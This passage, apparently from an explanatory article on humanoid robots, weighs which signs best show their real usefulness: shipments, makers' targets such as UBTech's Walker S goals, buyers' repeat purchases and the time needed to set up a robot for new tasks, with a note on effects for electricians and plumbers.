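| Skilled trades | Paid trials of robots that pull cable or join pipes | Robots still only mark, drill and carry |

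Shipments are the least useful of these signs, because governments and investors can raise them by ordering robots for research or display. Makers' targets are not much better. UBTech raised its 2026 target for Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, according to Counterpoint, but by November it was aiming for about 4,000 industrial and commercial humanoids. Morgan Stanley recommends watching repeat purchases, productive hours and efficiency compared with people. These would show whether the robots are worth their cost, but companies seldom publish them.

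The time needed to set up a robot for a new task may be the best evidence for settling the dispute. AgiBot took about four months to get its first workstation running. If AI can cut that to a few days for work as different as fitting connectors and sorting covers, the number of tasks open to robots would grow much faster than sales figures suggest. But if set-up time fell only in factories, electricians and plumbers would be largely unaffected, because each repair they do is in effect a new task in a new place.
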